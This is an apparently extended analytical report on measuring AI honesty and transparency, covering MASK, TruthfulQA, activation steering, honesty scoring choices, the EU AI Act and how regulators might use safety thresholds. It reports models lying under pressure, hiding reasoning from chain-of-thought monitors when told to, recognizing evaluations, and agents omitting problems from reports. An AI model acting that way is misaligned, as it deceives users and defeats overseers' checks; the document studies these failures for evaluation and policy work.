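Comparisons between models from the same company are more informative. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and was substantially better than its predecessors at controlling what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model may behave better while becoming harder to check. But Astra's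 better behaviour is less reassuring than it would be if its reasoning were easier to monitor, since reading a model's reasoning is one way to confirm that it is behaving well.

Developers can also ruin this measure by training on it. If they penalize a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. The share of reasoning that mentions misbehaviour would then fall, which could be mistaken for an improvement even though the model had become less transparent.

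### What a metric can support

Visible reasoning is the kind of transparency best suited to a metric, because the measurement can specify who reads the reasoning and why. For example, a developer could test a named monitor on a named model and set of tasks, and report that reading the reasoning raises the share of sabotage attempts caught from 60% to 85% at the same rate of false alarms. The result applies only to that version of the model and the kinds of sabotage tested.

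Individual items are better evidence of disclosure than their sum. Anyone can check whether a developer published the code and prompts for its safety tests. A score of 72 shows only that the developer met 72 of that year's 100 indicators, and the index team's choice of indicators determined how much each topic counted.

A general score is hardest to justify for explanations. A deletion test can show how much the model's confidence drops when the features named in an explanation are removed, if the tester can rule out the effect of damaging the input. But the test can't show that the explanation is faithful unless the tester has stated what the reader is supposed to learn from it. For the refused applicant, a count of how many people found the planted error would be more useful.

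## Worked case: honesty

Suppose a used-car dealer requires its chatbot to be honest, and a customer asks about a car that was once in a serious accident. The chatbot could fail this customer in four ways:

- Inaccuracy: the dealer's records leave out the accident, so the chatbot says there wasn't one.
- Poor calibration: the chatbot says it is 99% sure of the car's history, although it is right in only 70% of such cases.
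- Lying: the records show the accident, and the chatbot says there wasn't one.
- Misleading by omission: the chatbot praises the new tyres and the single previous owner and never mentions the accident.

Better records would fix the first failure but not the third. Only the last two are clearly dishonest in the ordinary sense of the word, and an overconfident chatbot is a borderline case. Each failure needs its own test, because a chatbot can avoid any one of them and still commit the others.

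### Why TruthfulQA mostly measures knowledge

TruthfulQA, a 2022 test that developers have often reported as a measure of honesty, contains questions that can lead a model to repeat popular misconceptions. Suppose one model has learned the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. It loses the mark for repeating the myth, even though it isn't lying. A second model has learned that the myth is false and answers correctly, but it would endorse the myth in an advertisement for brain pills. The test ranks the second model higher because none of its questions give a model a reason to lie.

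The history of the scores also suggests that TruthfulQA measures knowledge. Ren and colleagues write that larger models at first did worse on the test because they repeated more misconceptions, and that still larger models then did better. If the test measured honesty, models would have become less honest as they grew and then more honest. A simpler explanation is that they learned the myths first and the corrections later. This also fits the correlation of 0.81 that *Safetywashing* reports between TruthfulQA scores and general capability.

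### How MASK works

Ren and colleagues built MASK to separate lying from ignorance. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. The test applies this definition in five steps.

1. The testers choose a proposition with a checkable answer, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". The true rate was 11.4%.
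2. They ask the model about it neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two questions about related details. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If not, the model has no belief on the matter.
3. They give the model a pressure prompt, which makes a false statement useful. For example, the model might have to write to a journalist on behalf of a politician who claims to have almost ended poverty.
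4. An AI judge reads each response and records which answer it commits to, if any. "Some people say" commits to nothing.
5. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the model has lied.

A model that wrongly believes the rate was below 5%, and tells the journalist so, is inaccurate but honest. A separate test measures accuracy by comparing the model's belief with the truth.

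The full set has 1,500 examples, 500 of them private. In early 2025, Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and reported that none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, although their full table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 47.6%. Across the 27 models with known training compute, those trained with more compute tended to have higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty scores (−0.60). In a post about the benchmark, they say they are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale, because other versions of the honesty score gave weaker correlations.

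Scores have risen since. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses the private examples, they range from 42.4 to 96.3, and the top four models are statistically tied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.3 normally and 82.1 when it reasons before answering, so evaluators have to report the reasoning setting along with the model's name.

The rise doesn't necessarily mean that models lie less in ordinary use. People wrote the pressure prompts by trying them on seven models from 2024, and a later filter kept only prompts to which a model had responded deceptively. The prompts are therefore unusually good at making those models lie and may be less effective on later ones. Newer models may also recognize the test. The evaluator Apollo Research, quoted by the news site Transformer, said that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way because the model was aware of being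 evaluated.

The judge is another source of error. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels led to the same result as the automated process in 86.4% of them. With so few examples, the true figure could plausibly be between 81% and 92%. The sample also averages about five examples per model, which is too few to show whether the judge makes more mistakes on some models than others.

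### Does MASK measure lying?

Ren and colleagues' definition requires a belief and an intent to deceive, and neither is easy to establish in a language model.

MASK treats consistent answers as evidence of belief. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute whether models believe anything in the human sense, but reply that models store facts and use them across contexts. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also send a traveller there when asked for directions to the capital. Larger models also gave consistent answers more often, as one would expect if they had more stable beliefs.

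The reply is good enough for many purposes. A customer who gets one answer to a neutral question and the opposite answer when a sale is at stake has grounds for complaint, whether or not the chatbot really has beliefs. But a neutral question is still a prompt, and a model can answer it falsely too. If a developer trained the dealer's chatbot to deny accidents in every context, its answers would be consistent and MASK would count them as honest. MASK can therefore detect lies that depend on pressure, but not lies that a model tells all the time. About 27% of the private examples have no belief questions. In those examples, the prompt supplies the fact, and the testers assume that the model believes it.

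Ren and colleagues assume intent rather than checking for it separately, saying that it is "built into the fabric of the examples". They tried to justify the assumption by making the situations realistic. They avoided obvious fiction, placeholder names such as "John Doe", and prompts that might change the model's beliefs by citing new evidence.

MASK also asked GPT-4o, after it had answered under pressure, whether its previous response was honest, using wording meant to free it from its role. Its answers matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases classed as honest or lying. This is weaker support than it seems, because GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of all examples and was honest in 21.8%. If the check covered the same mix, a model that always said it had been dishonest would have matched 67% of the time. Such an admission also shows only that the model can recognize a false statement afterwards,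 not that it meant to mislead anyone at the time.

Better evidence comes from a comparison with models' stated preferences. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes that included honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet with the cash inside, and dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that placed more value on the honest outcomes lied less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.5 when all examples were included. The two methods are quite different, so their agreement is convergent evidence, though both results could reflect how much honesty training a model received.

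The definition also leaves open whether a model lies when it follows an instruction to write something false. Scale Labs says that 15 to 25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of the disinformation prompts, directly ask the model to take a position it disbelieves. These prompts make up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the private set. Ren and colleagues reply that the resulting text could deceive a real audience, such as the readers of a press statement. They also excluded prompts that openly tell the model to "lie" or "fabricate".

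But a ghostwriter who drafts a false press release at a client's request has helped the client lie to others without lying to the client, and that is wrong for a different reason. If the dealer requires that the chatbot not deceive customers, these examples belong in a separate test. Removing them might not change the average much, because Ren and colleagues found that no category contributed a disproportionate share of the lies. It could still change how particular models compare.

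### What to do with evasive answers

MASK's honesty score penalizes only lies, so a model that evades 90 questions out of 100 and lies on the other 10 scores 0.9, although it never gives an honest answer. A model that answers 50 questions honestly and lies on the other 50 scores 0.5.

A reader of the post about MASK proposed dividing the number of honest cases by the total number of honest and lying cases. The first model would still score 0.5, but the second would score 0. The table applies both rules to results from early 2025.

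| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | MASK score | Honest share of honest and lying cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9 | 51% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% | 21.5% | 51.0% | 78.5 | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.7% | 48.4% | 30.9% | 51.6 | 30% |

The two rules reverse the order of the first three models. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, was accurate on only 23% of the examples. It often has no stable belief to contradict, and its ignorance counts as honesty in the score. This accounts for part of the negative correlation between the score and compute. When Ren and colleagues dropped the examples on which a model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative.

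One of them told the reader that the two rules are equally valid, but defended counting evasions. A model that always evades tells no lies, so its lie rate should be zero. The other rule, which excludes evasions, also judges each model on a different set of examples. That defence works if the score is called a lie rate, but it doesn't justify calling it an honesty score. Publishing the three shares separately would avoid the problem and let readers decide how bad an evasion is.

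Papers already seem to use "honesty" for two different scales. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) reports a MASK honesty of 20.8 for Llama 3.1 8B before any intervention. This is close to the 18.8% of cases in which Ren and colleagues found the model explicitly honest, and far from the 76.5 it would get on their score. Another paper reports an honesty of 53.6 for Llama 3.3 70B, which is close to its MASK score of 55.1 and far from its explicitly honest share of 24.7%. Comparing the two papers' figures would greatly exaggerate the difference between the models.

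### Raising the score by steering

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used that second figure as the baseline for an experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They had Llama 3.3 70B respond both honestly and dishonestly in 50 scenarios and found a direction in its internal activity that separated the two kinds of response. They then pushed the activity towards the honest side as the model responded. The most effective of their three methods raised its MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and a gentler one raised it to 75.5%.

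The model's lie rate fell by 27.6 points, but this alone doesn't show that it became more honest, because the published score doesn't separate honest answers from evasions. The explicitly honest share would rise from about 25% to 52% if every avoided lie became an honest answer, but would stay at 25% if every one became an evasion.

Steering could also have damaged the model's knowledge, leaving it with fewer stable beliefs to contradict. The most effective method lowered accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 82.2% to 65.8%. The gentler one lowered it only to 78.9% and still produced most of the gain on MASK, so damage probably does not explain the whole effect.

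Herbster and colleagues' other tests help. In one, the prompt describes a mistake the model made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and includes an instruction to deflect questions. A judge scores how fully the model discloses the mistake. The average rose from 24 out of 100 to 77 with the strongest method and 62 with the gentler one. Non-committal answers score at most 59, so evasion alone could not have produced either result. However, these scenarios closely resemble the ones used to derive the steering direction.

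The researchers also applied the method to Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors lie to the other players. When they steered the impostors towards honesty, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the strongest method and to 80% with the gentler one. They attribute the increase to honesty, saying that neither method measurably harms the model's abilities. The MMLU results contradict that claim for the strongest method, and a less able impostor would also lose more games. The 80% win rate is therefore better evidence of honesty's effect than the 95% one.

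An evaluator could also test for false confessions by asking the steered model about work in which it had made no mistakes. If it admitted to mistakes anyway, steering would have made it more likely to confess without making it more honest. Convincing evidence of greater honesty would combine a low rate of false confessions, a larger explicitly honest share on MASK, and unchanged answers to the neutral questions.

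### How the test shapes the answer

Unlike the steering experiments, which changed the model, *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) kept the model the same and changed the test. The model, GLM-5.2, played a text adventure with a limited number of moves and could end the game by giving a verdict on its quest. The game software tracked the quest's actual state, so no judge had to decide whether the verdict was right. A verdict of "complete" was always false, because the game ended automatically when a player completed the quest.

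At first the only verdicts were "complete" and "unreachable". Bronder then added "incomplete" and replayed the same four game worlds ten times each.

| Outcome | Two verdicts allowed | Three verdicts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22 | 7 |
| Unreachable | 16 | 0 |
| Incomplete | not available | 28 |
| Ran out of budget | 2 | 5 |

Strong claims ("complete" or "unreachable") fell from 38 of 40 games to 7 of 40. An evaluator who saw only the first column would have concluded that GLM-5.2 habitually overclaims, even though it had no way to make a weaker claim. The two sets of games were run at different times, so some of the change could come from updates to the hosted model. The table also doesn't show that the model chose "incomplete" out of honesty, because that verdict can never be proved wrong and is therefore also the safest choice.

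In another comparison, Bronder told the model one more rule, that a quest is completed only by naming the target site along with its token and that declaring it complete achieves nothing. False verdicts fell from 18 of 59 games to 0 of 58. Some of this drop came from the model giving fewer verdicts, in 10 of the informed games compared with 43 of the others. Among games with a verdict, false ones fell from 18 of 43 to 0 of 10. If the rate had stayed at 18 in 43 and the games were independent, the chance of no false verdicts in ten would be about 0.4%. So the model seems to have made many of its false claims because it did not know what counted as success.

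A recording error can attribute a claim to a model that never made it. The model wrote "But I do not halt yet", but a second model, which translated the first model's messages into game commands, recorded a verdict of "complete" with 75% confidence.

All of this comes from one model in one invented world, and Bronder does not expect the effect sizes to carry over to other systems. The checks suggested here take little enough work to use elsewhere. An evaluator can include a weaker claim among the allowed answers, run a version of the test that discloses what counts as success, report how many runs reach a verdict, and repeat each setup at least ten times. Repetition matters because, in three of the four original worlds, no outcome occurred in more than seven of the ten identical runs.

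### Admitting ignorance

Bronder's third verdict let the model admit that it did not know. Şenol, Bernard and Liu proposed a measure of how well models do this, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (September 2026). They call an agent epistemically honest if it asserts things only as strongly as its evidence warrants. Their 3,000 questions concern things a model probably cannot know: invented people and places, events after its training, very obscure facts, and values deleted from a document.

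The quotient combines three scores:

0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance of false claims + 0.25 × calibration

Restraint is the share of questions on which the model declines to answer or hedges. Avoidance of false claims is the share on which it makes no unqualified false claim. Calibration compares its stated confidence with its accuracy on the questions it answers. Fourteen models scored between 0.31 (GPT-4o mini) and 0.81 (Claude 5 Sonnet).

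A model can do well on one part of honesty and worse on another. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest restraint (0.86) but a calibration of only 0.58, while GPT-5.4 mini had low restraint (0.28) and better calibration (0.63). Across the fourteen models, restraint did not reliably predict calibration, though the sample is too small to show that the two are unrelated. Rankings also varied with the kind of question. Nova Pro came tenth on questions about invented things but first on noticing that a value was missing from a document.

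Şenol and colleagues chose the weights themselves. Under these weights, declining a question earns credit for both restraint and avoidance, 0.75 in total, while a correct, unqualified answer earns only 0.45. Calibration aside, a model that knows an obscure fact therefore scores higher by falsely saying "I don't know". This matters mainly for the obscure facts, where models gave correct, unqualified answers 23.6% of the time.

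The check for blanket refusal was to put the deleted values back into the documents. Models then answered 99.2% of the questions correctly, so they had not been refusing everything. The other three kinds of question had no such check.

The automatic scoring is also rough. Two people who labelled 560 responses agreed closely (0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but agreement between the automatic labels and the final human labels was only 0.41. The automatic scores for restraint were also too low by an average of 0.14, and the size of the error varied between model families. When Şenol and colleagues recalculated the quotient from the human labels, the same four Claude models ranked highest but in a different order, so the exact ranking is not very reliable.

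This measure and MASK cover different failures. A model that confidently describes an invented institute may believe what it says, in which case it has claimed more than it could know but hasn't lied. Even if a model always matches its confidence to its evidence when asked neutrally, it could still lie under pressure.

### Leaving things out

Neither measure covers the chatbot that praises the tyres and never mentions the accident. Ren and colleagues deliberately limited MASK to false statements. A response that misleads by omission counts as evasive, so it raises the model's score. In their reply to the reader, they acknowledge that such omissions manipulate what users believe and suggest measuring them in future work.

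Omissions matter more as people hand whole tasks to AI agents and read only the final report. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarize a company's sales in four regions, but the file for one region is missing. The agent could summarize the other three accurately and not mention the fourth. The reader would probably assume the summary was complete, but comparing the agent's statements with its beliefs would not reveal the problem, because every statement would be true.

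To measure omissions, an evaluator has to decide beforehand what the agent should disclose, because every report leaves out most of what its writer knows, and most of those omissions are harmless. One workable rule is that an agent must mention anything that would change what the user does next. Under this rule, the agent must mention the missing file but not that another file took two attempts to open. People will disagree about less clear cases, so the evaluator should publish the list of required disclosures with the score.

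The evaluator also has to separate concealment from failure to notice. Suppose the evaluator plants an obstacle in each of 100 tasks, and the agent mentions it in 60 reports. The action log shows that the agent met the obstacle in 80 tasks, including those 60. So the agent failed to report an obstacle it had met in 20 of 80 tasks, or 25%, and it never met the obstacle in the remaining 20. The log is better evidence than the agent's written reasoning, which may be incomplete. The evaluator can also run tasks without obstacles to check whether the agent reports problems that do not exist, as an agent trained only to mention obstacles might.

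## Choosing what to write into the requirement

Legislators usually have to write a requirement before anyone knows how to test for it. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, avoids this difficulty by setting no numerical thresholds. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, while cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, including inputs altered to cause mistakes. Developers must state their accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use, but the Act doesn't specify which metrics to use.

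Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organization that uses the system, such as a bank that uses it to decide on loans. This wording is easier to test than the word "transparent" alone, because it specifies who must understand the output and what they must be able to do with it. A tester could show bank employees a set of outputs and count how many they interpret correctly. The Act doesn't specify how many would be sufficient.

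Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and carry out and document adversarial testing. The models don't have to reach any particular result, so a developer whose model did badly would still have met this duty to test. But the same article separately requires developers to reduce systemic risks.

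### The missing standards

The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write, to turn phrases like "appropriate level" into something testable. Authorities presume that a system conforming to such a standard meets the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that these standards are late. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which covers how a company manages quality, came out in October 2026. The rest are still in development.

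Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Raposo objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time.

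Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025, but the Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, and following the code does not give them the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. In its 2023 risk management framework, NIST asks organizations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. A January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, starts with defining the purpose of an evaluation and choosing a benchmark to fit it, then covers running the test and reporting the results. Neither document sets a pass mark.

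### Four ways to use a metric

Whoever fills these gaps has to decide how much should depend on the score. The table shows four options for the used-car dealer's chatbot.

| Use of the metric | What the requirement might be |
|---|---|
| Pass threshold | The dealer may use the chatbot only if it denies a recorded accident in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations |
| Evidence in an argument | The developer must argue that the chatbot won't deceive customers, citing the denial rate along with other evidence |
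| Trigger for review | An inspector visits if more than 1 in 2,000 buyers complain about an undisclosed accident |
| No metric | The chatbot must show every customer the car's full accident record |

### The case for a crude threshold

A speed limit of 50 km/h is a crude rule, because an alert driver at 55 may be safer than a tired one at 45. A rule to "drive safely" could in principle treat both correctly, but drivers wouldn't know in advance what it required, two police officers could judge the same driving differently, and a driver with a good lawyer could dispute every fine.

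Thresholds for AI have the same advantages. A small developer can find out what it must achieve before it builds anything, and it faces the same limit as a large competitor. An inspector doesn't have to win an argument with the company's experts, who know the system better. Because the limit is public, people can campaign to change it if it's wrong, whereas mistakes in a private judgement can go unnoticed for years. A regulator could reasonably prefer a threshold on a mediocre metric to a case-by-case judgement that the largest companies know how to influence.

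However, speed limits work partly because the easiest way to obey one is to slow down, which makes the road safer. By contrast, a developer can meet a limit on lying by making its chatbot evasive. Optimizing against public tests is also getting easier. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods that raised a model's scores on public safety benchmarks. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor, and the best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The gains carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for and to longer simulated conversations, so the methods did more than fit the test. This is encouraging for thresholds, although these checks were also tests, not real use.

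### How many clean trials a threshold needs

If a system's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no failures to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, and about 3 million to support a claim of fewer than 1 in a million.

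Running 3,000 trials is easy for a chatbot that answers in seconds but harder for an agent that works for hours. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Those tasks tested ability rather than safety, but 38 safety trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 8%.

The rule can also reject good systems. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials has a tenth of the allowed failure rate, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The regulator can reduce this risk by requiring about 4,740 trials and allowing one failure. A system exactly at the limit would still pass only 5% of the time, but the chance of rejecting the better system would fall from 26% to about 8%.

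Retests weaken the guarantee. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once if its developer can run the test ten times. The regulator therefore has to count every attempt. People also have to confirm each failure that an automated judge reports, because a single false flag would make even a perfect system fail.

### When the trials are dependent or unlike real use

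Testers often reach a large number of trials by repeating a small set of scenarios. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 100 scenarios with 30 runs each, and the system is either safe in a scenario or fails in about half of its runs. Thirty runs would almost certainly reveal a dangerous scenario, but the repeats add very little beyond that, so the tester has in effect checked 100 scenarios. If there are no failures, up to about 3% of all such scenarios could still be dangerous, which allows an overall failure rate of up to 1.5%, or 15 times the limit.

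A test without failures can't show whether failures tend to come from the same scenarios. The tester has to know that from the design of the test or from earlier versions that did fail.

The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. If 5% of the dealer's customers write in Polish and all the test conversations are in English, the trials give no information about that 5%. If the chatbot fails in a tenth of the Polish conversations, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%, five times the limit, and running 30,000 more trials in English would not reveal it. The trials are also unrepresentative if the model behaves better when a conversation looks like a test.

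Many existing benchmarks would fail this condition. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, first published in January 2026, reviewed 210 of them and found that 143 (68%) rely on isolated single-turn interactions (one prompt and one response). Good results on such a test are weak evidence of safety in a long conversation where someone works gradually towards a harmful request. The review recommends reporting results as observed frequencies rather than probabilities, because a probability of failure would have to account for how people really use the system.

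It also advises treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do for bridges. This is prudent where a test leaves out some risks. But the failure rate in use can also be lower than the measured one, as it was for the six models that behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real work.

### Severity times likelihood

A failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000 doesn't account for how serious each failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 79% of the benchmarks it reviewed rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. It proposes expressing risk as severity times likelihood, which is standard practice in safety engineering.

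Estimating the likelihood requires knowing how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

In one benchmark, the older model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, these made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of requests, respectively. Multiplying the failure rates by these shares gives about one unrefused self-harm request per 90,000 requests overall, and one unrefused hateful request per 15,000. By this estimate, failures on hateful requests are about six times as common, although the benchmark rates differed only by a factor of two. Self-harm would still be the greater risk if each self-harm failure did more than six times as much damage.

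Someone therefore has to put numbers on severity, and a rating from 0 to 3 isn't enough, because it gives only an order. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. When the reviewers tried their method on mental-health advice for American teenagers, they asked experts to turn four levels of severity into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Because the weights are explicit, people can see that ten cases at the second level count as much as one at the highest, and can disagree with that.

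In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave a less than good response 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use it. A regulator with few inspectors should start with the more popular model. But if the regulator used the estimate as a pass mark, it would hold models that perform equally well to different standards and lose the equal treatment that makes thresholds attractive. The estimate also depends on rough guesses about how many teenagers use each product and how often.

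### When judgement carries the conclusion

For the gravest risks, nobody has a test that could support a threshold, so developers present an argument instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment (models acting on aims that their developers did not intend) into numbered claims. One is that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Another is that undetected severe misalignment that would show up in all contexts is "very unlikely". Test results are only part of the support, which also includes experience with earlier models and the company's monitoring.

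This approach suits metrics of modest validity, because no single score decides the outcome and critics can challenge each claim separately. But the strength of the whole argument is hard to judge when likelihoods are stated in words. If harm requires two independent failures and each is "unlikely", the chance of harm is 1% when "unlikely" means 10%, and 9% when it means 30%.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

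Their main reason also rests on judgement. Mythos 5 was one of the models the report covered, and the 38 tasks METR gave it in June were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this conclusion partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

Expert judgement can use evidence that fits no metric, and for now it may be the best guide to such risks, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, though it made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment, saying the information could help other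 AI developers.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that we can't develop safety standards if we have to rely on opaque judgement. She also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Both points seem right, so evaluators have to use judgement for now, but their judgements will be of little help in writing a standard unless developers publish more of the evidence.

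Adding a threshold doesn't make a requirement more predictable if nobody agrees on how to measure whether a system has crossed it. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of this ability had saturated, so they could no longer settle whether a model had crossed the threshold.

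### Using the score to trigger a review

A metric can also be useful if people only use it to decide where to look. Suppose a regulator oversees 200 systems, of which ten are dangerous. A test that flags 90% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the others would flag nine dangerous systems and 38 acceptable ones. Banning every flagged system would keep 38 acceptable products off the market to stop nine dangerous ones, whereas reviewing them would mean 38 unnecessary reviews. A metric that catches most problems but raises many false alarms is therefore better suited to triggering reviews than bans.

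One dangerous system still gets no flag, and if the regulator reviews 15 of the 153 unflagged systems at random, it has only about a 10% chance of including that one. Random checks are better at revealing that the test has stopped working. If five of the 15 turned out to be dangerous, the regulator would know that developers had learned to avoid the flag. Developers have less reason to try this than under a pass threshold, because a flag leads to a review and not the loss of the product, but a company with something to hide will still want to avoid the review. Complaints and incident reports from real use are good triggers for a review because nobody has to guess whether a test resembles deployment, but they arrive only after someone may have been harmed.

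### Requiring an action instead of a score

If no available metric is valid enough even for a trigger, the requirement can specify what the developer must do. Article 55's duty to conduct and document adversarial testing is an example. An inspector can check whether qualified outsiders tested the model, whether they had enough access and whether anyone acted on their findings, without agreeing on how to score the results. A developer could still follow every step and release a dangerous system, so the duty needs to name someone who can stop the release and who must give reasons for allowing it.

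Sometimes requiring a specific action removes the need to measure anything. For example, the requirement could be that a chatbot display the full accident record. The chatbot could still mislead a customer about the accident, but the customer would have the facts on the screen.

For dangerous failures, the best choice is often a one-sided threshold, which gives the regulator a fixed rule for rejecting systems without relying on the same rule to approve them. A system that gives detailed weapons instructions in 5% of confirmed trials should fail, regardless of its developer's other arguments. A system with no such failures in 3,000 trials should go on to the next stage, where its developer has to argue that the trials resemble real use. An ordinary pass threshold is enough for failures that are frequent, minor and easy to recognize, such as giving a wrong opening time, because a few thousand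 trials can show whether the system meets it, and wrongly passing or failing a system does little harm.

### A record to accompany the metric

Whichever use a regulator picks, more people will see the score than its caveats. Only 34% of the benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* specify which risks they leave out. Attaching a short record to the score would help keep the caveats with it. The example below is for the dealer's chatbot and uses invented figures.

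| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a customer asks in English about accidents, and the records show one, version 3 of the chatbot denies it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations |
| Definition | A denial is a statement that the car had no accident, or that the records show none, when the chatbot has the accident record in its context. Evasions and omissions don't count |
| Scale type | Absolute for the share of conversations with a denial; at most ordinal for honesty |
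| Instrument | 3,500 conversations, each about a different car, with questions drawn at random from last quarter's customers. An AI judge flags possible denials and two people read each one. They confirmed none |
| Validity evidence | The judge caught 190 of 200 denials that staff had planted. A copy of the chatbot with instructions to hide accidents failed in 61% of conversations |
| Known distortions | An evasive chatbot would pass. The chatbot may recognize test conversations. The records come in only three formats, so failures may cluster |
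| Expiry condition | Any change to the model, its instructions or the records software; any training on the test conversations; one confirmed denial in real use; or 12 months |

The tester ran 3,500 conversations instead of 3,000 because the judge misses some denials. Even if it catches only 90% of them, the upper bound is 3/(0.9 × 3,500), or just under 1 in 1,000. The claim specifies English because the test included no other language. A Polish-speaking customer can see from the first line that the result doesn't apply to them, and a buyer who cares about omissions can see from the second that the test didn't cover omissions.

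The expiry condition matters because tests lose their usefulness quickly. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, including about 43% of those less than two years old. Expiry also affects what the dealer should choose. Each time the developer updates the model, someone has to run another 3,500 conversations and read the flagged ones. If updates come every month, putting the accident record at the top of every chat may be cheaper.
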